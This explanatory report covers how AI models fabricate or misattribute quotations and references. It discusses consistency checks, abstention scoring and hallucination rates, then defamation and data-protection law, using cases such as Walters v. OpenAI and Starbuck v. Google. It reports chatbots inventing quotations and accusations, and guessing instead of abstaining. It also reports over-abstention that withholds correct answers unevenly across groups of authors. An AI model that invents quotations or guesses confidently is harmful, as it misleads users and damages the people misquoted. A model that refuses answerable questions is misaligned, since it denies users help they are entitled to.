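*Follow-up questions* test whether a model gives consistent details about its answer. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. They had six models each suggest 1,000 titles of computer science papers and books. A web search for the exact title found no match for 47% of GPT-4's titles and a larger share of the other models'. For each title, the researchers asked the model directly, ten times, whether the work existed. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the work's authors in three separate sessions and comparing the lists.

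For GPT-4, both approaches worked well, with an AUC of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither approach worked well for the smaller Llama models. Combining the two did best for every model.

The equivalent question for quotations is when, where and to whom the person said it. If a model's answers place the same remark in a 2011 speech, a 2014 interview and a letter, the model probably has no record of the occasion. A consistent answer is useful even if it is wrong, because it gives a checker a recording or page to look up. But a model may also give inconsistent answers about some genuine quotations. A politician may use the same line in twenty speeches, so several answers could be right. The model may also have learned a remark without its date.

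Agrawal and colleagues also found that some invented titles passed the consistency check. GPT-4 made up "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" and, in two of three sessions, attributed it to John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Similarly, a model might place any solemn sentence by a president in the inaugural address every time because that is a likely occasion.

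### The audit of invented references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a March 2026 audit of 69,557 academic citations, found that references were more likely to be real when they recurred across runs or models. Ten models answered each request three times without search, and software looked for every reference in three scholarly databases. The share it couldn't confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the references that appeared in at least two of the three runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one. Of the titles that three or more models produced, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those from a single model.

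The rise from 28.6% to 88.9% overstates what a user would gain by keeping only repeated references, because it compares them with unrepeated ones. The better baseline is the share of all citations that were real, which was about 58% counting repeats. The user would also discard the real references that were not repeated. There are probably more of these than the audit counted, because a second check of 75 unconfirmed references found that eight were real.

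About 58% of the unconfirmed references scored just below the threshold for a match, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. In the terms used for quotations, many were probably altered rather than fabricated.

The audit's prompt told the models to cite only papers they were "confident exist", but also to list at least eight. The minimum may well have led them to include papers they were unsure of. A request for "five quotations from Angela Merkel" could have the same effect, so "up to five" would be a better request.

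### Does agreement work for quotations?

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit with quotations. Its result should carry over best to invented wording, because a model that makes up a sentence will probably make up a different one next time. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same kind of instability when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The result is weaker evidence about quotations that appear in only one of a model's answers, because a well-documented speaker has many genuine ones to choose from. Asking for a remark on a particular subject and occasion would narrow the choice and make repetition more informative.

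A filter that accepts an answer when repeated runs agree should fail for popular misattributions. In the earlier example with 900 false credits to Einstein and 30 right ones, the model would name Einstein about 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, and the chance that at least two of three runs named him would be over 99.9%. The filter would approve the misattribution and usually reject the right name on the rare occasions when it came up. If the 900 false credits were spread evenly over 45 people, at least two of the three runs would agree only about 7% of the time, and the filter would nearly always reject the answer, as it should.

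Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, distinguish random guesses, which change when the prompt changes, from persistent misconceptions, which don't. They find that many false answers are random guesses, which can be caught by checking whether the model's answers to different prompts agree. Agrawal and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated only if it has no basis in the training data, so their study excludes persistent misconceptions such as common myths that a model learned from the web.

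A model can give a wrong answer consistently even if no web page credits the quotation to the wrong person. Berman and colleagues suggest that a model with no memory of a quotation may work out what kind of person would have said it. That guess could be the same every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answer about the lie-detector test in *Seinfeld* was.

Asking several models doesn't solve this, because they learn from many of the same web pages. Asking a model for the date and place of the remark might solve it. Most aggregators give neither for Einstein's supposed remark, so a model that always names Einstein may still give a different date or place each time. Testers could try this on documented misattributions, with genuine quotations from equally famous people as a control. They could also rerun AttriBench, for which Berman and colleagues had each model answer every prompt three times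 but published only averages. Comparing the three names would be an easy way to measure how well agreement predicts the right speaker.

### Making abstention pay

A confidence figure is useful only if the model, or the software around it, acts on it. Because ordinary scoring rewards guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose a rule with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

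$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points. (At $t=0.75$ it costs 3, although the 2025 version of the paper gives 2.)

Suppose a model faces 100 quotations and knows its chances of naming the right speaker:

| Chance of being right | Quotations | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers | Score at $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
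| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 | 49 − 9 = 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 | 24 − 54 = −30 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2 − 162 = −160 |

Answering everything gives the highest accuracy, 75%, but a score of −150. Answering only the first group lowers accuracy to 49% and raises the score to 40. GPT-5.1 got 26.7% right and about 60.3% wrong on AttriBench's race-and-gender set, which under this rule would have scored about −516 per 100 quotations, far worse than never naming anyone. The model wasn't told of any such penalty, and might have abstained more if it had been.

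*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule but multiplies every score by $1-t$. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper warns that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can estimate its chance of being right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a 4-point penalty, equivalent to a threshold of 0.8, without telling the systems, which measures how products behave by default. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in the prompt, which tests whether a model can adapt to it.

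So far, models adapt poorly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models the rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

Moon's small models hardly responded to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it. Moon also trained one model to abstain according to the threshold. At 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but over 90% when the prompt began "Keep your reply to a few words." Developers therefore can't assume that more frequent abstention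 reflects a model's chance of being right. Testers should try several thresholds and check that the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, and that the ones it still answers are the ones it gets right.

Software can apply the threshold instead. Moon had the models answer every question, corrected their true-or-false probabilities, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At 0.5, this kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, though 82% of those answers were right. The software's advantage mostly disappeared at higher thresholds, and the correction used known answers to the test questions, which a developer wouldn't have.

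### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025) built a penalty for guessing into AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and refusals leave it unchanged, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5, a much more lenient threshold than 0.9.

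The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the improvement didn't come only from abstaining more often.

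In the rankings that Artificial Analysis published around that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a main score of 43. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of all questions and abstained on about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%. Astra's best main score was only slightly higher, at 44, so a model can make up for frequent guessing with higher accuracy.

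MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in those rankings, at 1%. A model gets a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. The rate therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Those figures can't be measuring the same thing as the 51%. None of these figures is a misquotation rate, since AA-Omniscience covers facts in general. But a model that guesses at half the facts it doesn't know is likely to guess at speakers too, and exact wording may be even harder to get right.

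### "Often attributed to"

Models can also express doubt in words, as in "This is often attributed to Einstein." That sentence is true whether or not he said the line, so a model can use it to avoid being wrong without informing readers. It is informative if the answer also includes what is known, such as where the line first appeared and that nobody has traced it to him, but without those details most readers will remember only Einstein's name.

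The phrase is also useless if a model attaches it to everything. Suppose 10% of the quotations people ask about are misattributed, and a model uses the phrase for 90% of those and for 10% of the genuine ones. Half the quotations with the phrase are misattributed, so it is a strong warning. If the model used it for 85% of the genuine ones instead, only about 11% of the quotations with the phrase would be misattributed, and readers would learn almost nothing from it. Testers can calculate this share from the documented misattributions and genuine quotations they already use.

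Testers need a fixed rule for scoring hedged answers such as "often attributed to Einstein." If they count every hedge as an abstention, a model can name Einstein each time without losing a point. But treating all hedges as plain attributions would penalize a model for correctly reporting that a quotation is apocryphal. A workable rule is to count the phrase as naming Einstein unless the answer also states that the source is missing, disputed or someone else.

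The rule for counting abstentions can greatly change the results. For one of Moon's models, a language model grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%.

A good hedge also identifies which part is in doubt. If a model says "Merkel made this point in 2011, but I can't confirm the exact words," a reporter knows to find the speech or to paraphrase, which wouldn't be clear from "I'm not certain about this quote."

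### The cost of declining

When a model abstains, it may withhold several right attributions for each wrong one it avoids. In the example with 100 quotations, a model with a threshold of 0.9 declines to answer for the group it would get right 80% of the time, which avoids 6 wrong names but withholds 24 right ones. At 0.75, the model would score 6 points by answering for the same group, so it should answer. A newspaper about to print the quotation would be better served by the higher threshold, while a researcher who wants a lead and will check it could use the lower one.

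Cautious prompts can prevent many more correct answers than that. One of Moon's models, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5 when the prompt offered "I abstain". When it had to answer, it got 32% of those 483 right, so the prompt prevented about 155 correct answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from giving any unsupported answers, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. That test had only 50 questions, so the 10% is rough.

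Abstaining also leaves out some groups of authors more than others. When the prompt asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 8.9% of AttriBench's quotations by White authors, 18.5% of those by Latino authors and 23.2% of those by Asian authors, although the groups were equally famous. A stricter threshold could widen these gaps, because the model was also less accurate for the groups it already left out more often. Testers should report abstention on genuine quotations separately for each group of speakers.

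A model that is unsure about a quotation usually has options besides refusing. If it is sure of the speaker's position but not the wording, it can paraphrase. If it knows the occasion, it can tell the user which transcript to check. A product with search can look up the quotation when the model's confidence is low, but a confident wrong answer, such as crediting Einstein with the "definition of insanity" line, wouldn't trigger that search.

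## Legal exposure for false quotations

In the United States, a person who sues over a false quotation usually has to prove that it is false, that it damaged their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. German law offers broader protection, because attributing invented words to someone can violate their rights even if it doesn't harm their reputation. None of the main lawsuits over model output centres on invented words attributed to the person suing, so a court hearing such a case would have to rely largely on older rulings about journalists.

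### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that harms somebody's reputation, and libel is its written form. The rules differ between US states, but the plaintiff (the person suing) generally has to prove six things:

1. The defendant communicated the statement to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication.
2. The statement was about the plaintiff.
3. It was false, and a reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.
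4. It would lower the plaintiff's reputation.
5. The defendant was at fault.
6. The plaintiff suffered harm.

Some states relax the last requirement. Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Delaware plaintiffs don't have to prove specific losses for certain kinds of accusation.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a chemist admitted in an interview, "I changed the figures because the grant depended on it." The answer names her, another person has read it, and a confession of fraud would damage any scientist's reputation. To win a defamation claim, she would still have to prove fault and, in many states, harm. If she had found the quotation by asking the chatbot about herself and nobody else had seen it, she would have no claim, because defamation requires publication to a third party.

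The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person may need to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this doesn't require spite. Public figures must also prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

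Politicians will usually find it harder than scientists to sue over the same kind of misquotation, because politicians are public figures and most scientists are not. But a scientist who campaigns on climate policy might count as a public figure for statements about that subject.

### The psychoanalyst and the tapes

The leading US decision on false quotations is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over six passages that purported to quote him in a New Yorker article by Janet Malcolm, who had interviewed him. None of the passages matched the more than 40 hours of taped interviews, although Malcolm maintained that some of their conversations had not been recorded.

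The Court described two ways a fabricated quotation can harm the speaker. It can attribute a false factual claim to them, as when an official is quoted admitting to a criminal conviction that never happened. It can also make the speaker look bad for having said it. For example, a scientist falsely quoted as calling herself the greatest chemist alive would look arrogant, even if the claim were true. Such quotations can do more damage than criticism from others, because readers assume that people don't condemn themselves without reason.

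A defamation claim over a flattering or harmless invented quotation would usually fail. The website that attributed an invented remark about robots and emotions to Reuben Binns gave him a view he more or less shared, so the words themselves are unlikely to have damaged his reputation. Some US states also allow claims for "false light", which covers highly offensive false portrayals even if they aren't defamatory, but a claim over a bland quotation would probably fail there too.

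The Court also decided how much a writer can change a quotation before it counts as false. Masson argued that knowingly changing anything beyond grammar or syntax should prove actual malice. The Court disagreed, because reporters working from notes often reconstruct what people said. It held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement", including meaning conveyed by the speaker's manner.

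But the Court also rejected a looser rule that lower courts had applied, under which a quotation was protected if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Quotation marks tell readers that they are getting the speaker's words and not the writer's interpretation of them. The justices then compared each passage with the tapes:

| Printed version | On the tapes | Could a jury find a material change? |
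|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He talked about great parties and a priceless library | Yes, though a closer question |
| He chose a middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" it | No |
| He didn't know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He had said it because he believed it | Yes |
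| He would be called "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | Nothing with the same substance or tone | Yes |
| He was "the wrong man" to do "the honorable thing" | He had also turned down the chance to save face and perhaps get his job back | Yes |

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, would have gone further than the majority. He objected that under its rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He argued that a writer who credits a speaker with words she knows he didn't say has published a knowing falsehood, and that a jury could then decide whether it was libellous.

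Masson won the right to a trial but eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second trial found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness libel law requires. So even a plaintiff with extensive recordings can fail to prove actual malice.

Many errors that a strict test counts would not matter in court. ChatGPT misquoted Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war", but he had called the policy stupid, so the change in meaning was probably immaterial. The false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre did change his position, as well as his tone with the word "turncoats". But many voters expect an opposition leader to attack defectors, so it might not have lowered his reputation. The Supreme Court accepted that a quotation in which Masson appeared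 to disavow his own lecture could injure a scholar's reputation. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who was credited with a sentence that contradicts her own theory, could make a similar argument.

### Publishers and falsely named sources

A newspaper or author who copies a model's false quotation has also published it. Under ordinary defamation law, people who repeat a false statement as their own are generally responsible for it, and getting it from somebody else is usually no defence. The developer's warnings about mistakes also do very little to protect the newspaper or author, because their readers saw only the quotation.

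If the speaker is a private person, the reporter's failure to open the primary record could be evidence of negligence, especially if the tool had linked to the recording, as it did in the Poilievre case. For a public figure, careless checking alone doesn't prove actual malice, because the plaintiff has to show that the writer seriously doubted the quotation or knew it was probably false. In *Masson*, a jury could consider, among other evidence, that Malcolm had the tapes, was not on a tight deadline, and had told her editor that all the quotations came from them. In a case about AI, the equivalent might be a saved chat containing a message to the reporter that the tool couldn't open the source.

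A chatbot may also attribute a quotation to a news outlet that never published it. The outlet isn't liable for those words because it didn't publish them, but it may have a claim of its own. In March 2023, Eugene Volokh, a US law professor, asked ChatGPT about a man he identifies only as R.R. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he writes that the chatbot invented a guilty plea for fraud and, when he asked for sources, supplied quotations about it attributed to the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post. He could find neither the quotations nor any such prosecution.

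R.R. would have the clearest defamation claim over an answer like this, since it falsely calls him a criminal and the invented quotations make the accusation more believable. Reuters would have to show that readers thought less of it for supposedly publishing the story, which would be difficult unless readers learned the story was false and blamed Reuters. An outlet may have a better claim under trademark law. In its December 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, which is mainly about copyright, The New York Times also alleges that false attributions damage the value of its name. One example is an answer from Microsoft's Bing Chat that included invented quotations from Moira Forbes, a media executive, and attributed them to a Times article.

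### Lawsuits against developers

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known US decision on whether a developer is liable for a model's false statement. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet, but later in the chat it described a lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the real case, of embezzling from the foundation.

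Walters also alleged in his complaint that ChatGPT supplied what it presented as text from the lawsuit. The case therefore involved an invented quotation, but ChatGPT attributed it to a legal document rather than to Walters. He sued over the accusation of embezzlement.

A judge in Georgia let the case proceed in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports. In May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The order, as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects the claim on several grounds:

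- **Meaning.** Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. A reasonable user in his position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. He established that it was false within about 90 minutes.
- **Negligence.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. The judge held that releasing a product known to make mistakes wasn't enough, because that would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been.
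- **Actual malice.** The judge considered Walters a public figure. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters didn't challenge that evidence.
- **Harm.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Riehl already had the real document, knew the subject and didn't believe the answer. A voter who reads an invented quotation from a senator might have no reason to doubt it. Goldman, a law professor who calls the lawsuit "terrible", cautions that its weakness limits what anyone can conclude about other cases from the decision.

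Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has claimed much larger losses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after Google searches led them to believe the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and, in a letter, put its damages at more than $24 million. None of the reported claims in the dispute involves invented quotations.

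In the latest known ruling in that case, a federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court in January 2026 because Google had waited too long to move it, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling didn't address whether Google was liable. Wolf River's cancelled contracts could supply the evidence of harm that Walters lacked, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes Wolf River's case as "considerably stronger" because of the company's economic losses.

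Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the lawsuit (Claims Journal, 2026). In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers, most of which contained accusations of sexual offences or other crimes. None of the answers, as the court summarises them, contains an invented quotation. The closest is a statement that he had falsely claimed to have served in the military.

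On 24 July 2026, in the latest known ruling, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. She didn't decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the facts a plaintiff alleges and ask only whether he could possibly win. Google didn't dispute that the answers were false, but argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages.

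Starbuck's main argument for actual malice is that Google had been warned. He had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 about false statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Google objected that he had not revealed what the letters said or shown that they reached the people responsible for the product. Adams replied that he could try to establish both later, when the parties exchange evidence. He will eventually have to prove that specific people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the risk that they were.

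He also relied on the chatbot's statements about itself, including that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory, which the judge called "sensational" but would not dismiss without evidence. The chatbot's statements are likely to be weak evidence at trial, because a model generates statements about its own design in the same way as any others and normally has no access to records of other users' conversations. Google's logs would be a much better source for the number of users.

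Adams distinguished the case from *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled only after seeing the evidence, including which warnings Riehl had received. She also noted that a Delaware plaintiff doesn't have to prove that readers believed a statement. But she left the effect of Google's warnings to be decided later, so a developer could still win with the argument about warnings that helped OpenAI.

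### Should developers have to check quotations?

After his experiment with R.R., Volokh wrote that he would have expected ChatGPT's creators to include software "to confirm that anything reported in quotation marks is actually a legit quote". He developed the legal argument in a longer article, *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023). A private person might prove negligence by showing that the developer had not adopted a reasonable safeguard, such as a quotation check. A public figure might prove actual malice if the developer had received a specific complaint about a false statement and done nothing to stop its product from repeating it.

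OpenAI's expert in *Walters* stated that nobody could predict every error, that a developer couldn't feasibly monitor the accuracy of text generated in near real time, and that trying would destroy much of the product's value. This argument is more convincing for facts in general than for quotations, because software can find quotation marks and search for the words between them. Many assistants can now search the web, though the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not.

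A quotation check removes some genuine quotations and misses some false ones. A court that required developers to check quotations would have to decide how many genuine quotations they could reasonably be expected to lose.

New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic proposed a test that could take this trade-off into account. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), the clinic filed a brief in *Walters* urging the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the error with a different design. The judge instead looked at the care that publishers in OpenAI's position normally take. Goldman points out that this favours the largest companies, because OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard".

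A filter added in response to a complaint may block one false sentence but miss the same claim in different words, while a broader filter could block accurate reporting about the person. Complaints can also be wrong, so a developer should check them against the primary record before suppressing a quotation. If the record supports the complaint and the product keeps producing the false version, the developer will find it much harder to claim it didn't know the quotation was false.

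### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, might block a defamation claim even if the plaintiff could prove every element. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. The protection doesn't extend to content that the service is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

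The obvious argument against immunity is that no other person provided the quotation a model invented. A developer could reply that the model builds its answers from other people's texts and a user's prompt, but this seems the weaker argument because nobody wrote the sentence before the model generated it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection, though his remark was not a ruling.

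The developer's legal exposure may depend on how the quotation went wrong. If an assistant accurately copies a false quotation from a website and names the site, the developer can plausibly claim that someone else provided the words. Its position is weaker if the model changed the wording or attached another person's name, and weakest if the quotation appears in no source. Logs of the pages the assistant retrieved could therefore be important evidence.

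The Delaware ruling didn't settle the question, because Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion. Two California rulings from March 2026 concern a related issue, whether Meta was immune from claims over fraudulent advertisements. According to Finnegan, a US law firm, the same judge issued both rulings on the same day but reached different conclusions. In *Bouck*, she let plaintiffs proceed with claims that Meta had helped scammers create their advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) says that under this theory, a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, but notes that the ruling came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts. Neither case involved defamation or a chatbot.

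### Germany, Britain and EU data protection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in 1980, in a case brought by Heinrich Böll, a Nobel laureate in literature. After terrorists murdered a Berlin judge in 1974, a broadcast commentator accused Böll of helping create the conditions for such violence. The commentator quoted him as calling the state a "dung heap" and describing it in other harsh terms. Some of the wording resembled a speech Böll gave in 1966, but the commentator had altered it.

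The Court held that a false quotation violates the speaker's general right of personality, which includes the right to decide how to present oneself in public. It reasoned that a quotation can be especially damaging because it makes the speaker a witness against himself, and that freedom of expression doesn't protect incorrect quotations. If a speaker's words are ambiguous, a critic may offer an interpretation but must label it as such. In *Masson*, the US Supreme Court later rejected the "rational interpretation" defence for a similar reason, but US plaintiffs still have to prove harm to their reputation, and public figures also have to prove actual malice.

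Someone misquoted in Germany could therefore object even if an American court would consider the false quotation harmless. A German court can order a publisher to stop repeating the words, but it normally awards money for the injury to the speaker's personality only if the violation is grave. Trivial changes in wording that don't affect how the speaker appears are unlikely to justify either remedy.

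In May 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google under German law over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. UTS (2026) describes the decision as a preliminary ruling with a temporary injunction. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the judges rejected this defence because the summary was a self-contained statement with no sign that it might be unreliable. The Georgia judge, by contrast, gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight.

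The Munich case, which involved false accusations rather than invented quotations, also contains unusually clear evidence that Google had notice of the problem. The publishers repeated their search on 10 February 2026, after sending Google a formal warning, and PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the answer was still similar in substance. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. The decision wasn't final when DW reported it, and Google planned to appeal.

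In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A company has to show serious financial loss. This would exclude many false quotations, especially if only one user saw them. But public figures don't have to prove actual malice, and a defendant who claims that a statement is substantially true has to prove it. A publisher can also defend a false statement on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. A newspaper that never checked a quotation's supposed source might struggle to show that its belief was reasonable.

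Data protection law offers a way to challenge false quotations that doesn't depend on harm to reputation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep information about identifiable living people accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Since a quotation credited to a named minister is information about her, a false one arguably breaches this duty even if it flatters her. The UK has kept a similar rule. The exemptions that news organisations have for journalism may not cover a chatbot.

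The privacy group noyb has cited the accuracy duty in complaints against OpenAI. A 2024 complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT got wrong, and a 2025 complaint concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. Neither involved a false quotation. A false quotation is also harder to correct in a model than in a database, because there is no single entry for the developer to edit. The developer may be able to block a particular answer, but the model could still produce the same quotation in response to a different prompt.

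### Quoting the dead

Most popular misattributions involve dead people, who can't be defamed under the usual US and English rules. Volokh made this point about an early false answer from ChatGPT. Einstein's heirs therefore couldn't sue for libel on his behalf over the line about insanity. A living relative could sue if a false quotation also damaged the relative's own reputation.

The GDPR doesn't cover the dead either, although EU countries can make their own rules. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised in 1971 that human dignity gives the dead some protection, but this is aimed at serious distortions of a person's life, not at every misquotation. A test mostly about Churchill, Lincoln and Einstein would therefore be a poor measure of a developer's legal risk, even if it measured accuracy well.

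### Measurements as evidence

A general error rate can't prove that a developer knew a particular quotation was false. The judge in *Walters* required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the particular answer "would probably be false". In the broadcasters' 2025 test, 12% of the answers with quotations had significant problems with the quotations, which is too low a rate to show that any particular one was probably false. A test limited to one kind of request could provide stronger evidence. If a developer's own results showed that most of its model's quotations from little-known politicians were invented, a plaintiff could argue that the developer knew any such quotation was probably false. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

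Different measurements could help with different parts of a case:

| Measurement | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, repeated before and after a complaint | Whether the developer acted on notice |
| Error rates with a quotation check on and off | Whether a reasonable safeguard was available |
| The same test on competing products | What level of care is normal |
| Alterations that change the meaning, counted separately | Whether a misquotation is material |
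| Screenshots or logs of the warnings shown | How a reasonable user would have read the answer |
| Server records of who received the quotation | Publication and the extent of the harm |

Whether a company had notice depends heavily on when the complaint was made and exactly what it said. Google could question Starbuck's letters partly because the court didn't know what they said. A speaker who complains should therefore include the prompt, the full answer, the date and the primary record that disproves the quotation. Testers should then repeat the prompt in the consumer app. In *Walters*, OpenAI pointed out that Riehl and Walters had tried to recreate the error and that there was no evidence ChatGPT had ever repeated it.

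Suppose a false quotation appears in 12 of 40 runs before the complaint and in none of 40 afterwards. This is good evidence that the developer did something, but it doesn't show that the error is gone. By the earlier calculation for a test that finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, so if 10,000 people asked the same question, up to about 700 could receive the false quotation.

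For negligence, testers can compare the harm that a check prevents with what it costs. A well-known formula from the US judge Learned Hand treats a precaution as reasonable if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B<P\times L$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 quotations, 120 of them false, the lenient check removed 108 false quotations and 44 genuine ones. If one in every 1,000 false quotations causes $50,000 of harm, the check prevents an expected $5,400 of harm, or $5.40 per quotation checked. It would be worthwhile only if its total cost, including the lost genuine quotations, were lower than that. The strict check removed six more false quotations but also 176 more genuine ones. It would prevent only another $300 of harm, or about $1.70 for each additional genuine quotation lost. On these invented figures, a developer could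 reasonably choose the lenient check. This comparison would fit the New York University clinic's test better than the Georgia judge's, because the judge looked for evidence of what careful publishers normally do.

Comparisons between products could supply that evidence. In the broadcasters' test, 4% of Copilot's answers that contained quotations had significant problems with those quotations, compared with 20% of Gemini's. A plaintiff could use such a gap to argue that lower error rates were achievable. Google could reply that faulty citations probably inflated Gemini's rate and that both products have since changed. An expert would therefore need a new test designed for the dispute.

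Testing can help developers defend themselves in court, though they may worry that it will create evidence against them. OpenAI won partly because it showed that it had tried to reduce errors, and Walters offered no expert evidence in reply. Test results are more likely to hurt a developer that finds a specific, recurring false quotation and does not fix it. A record of what the company found, what it changed and whether the error came back would be better evidence of reasonable care than a low average error rate.
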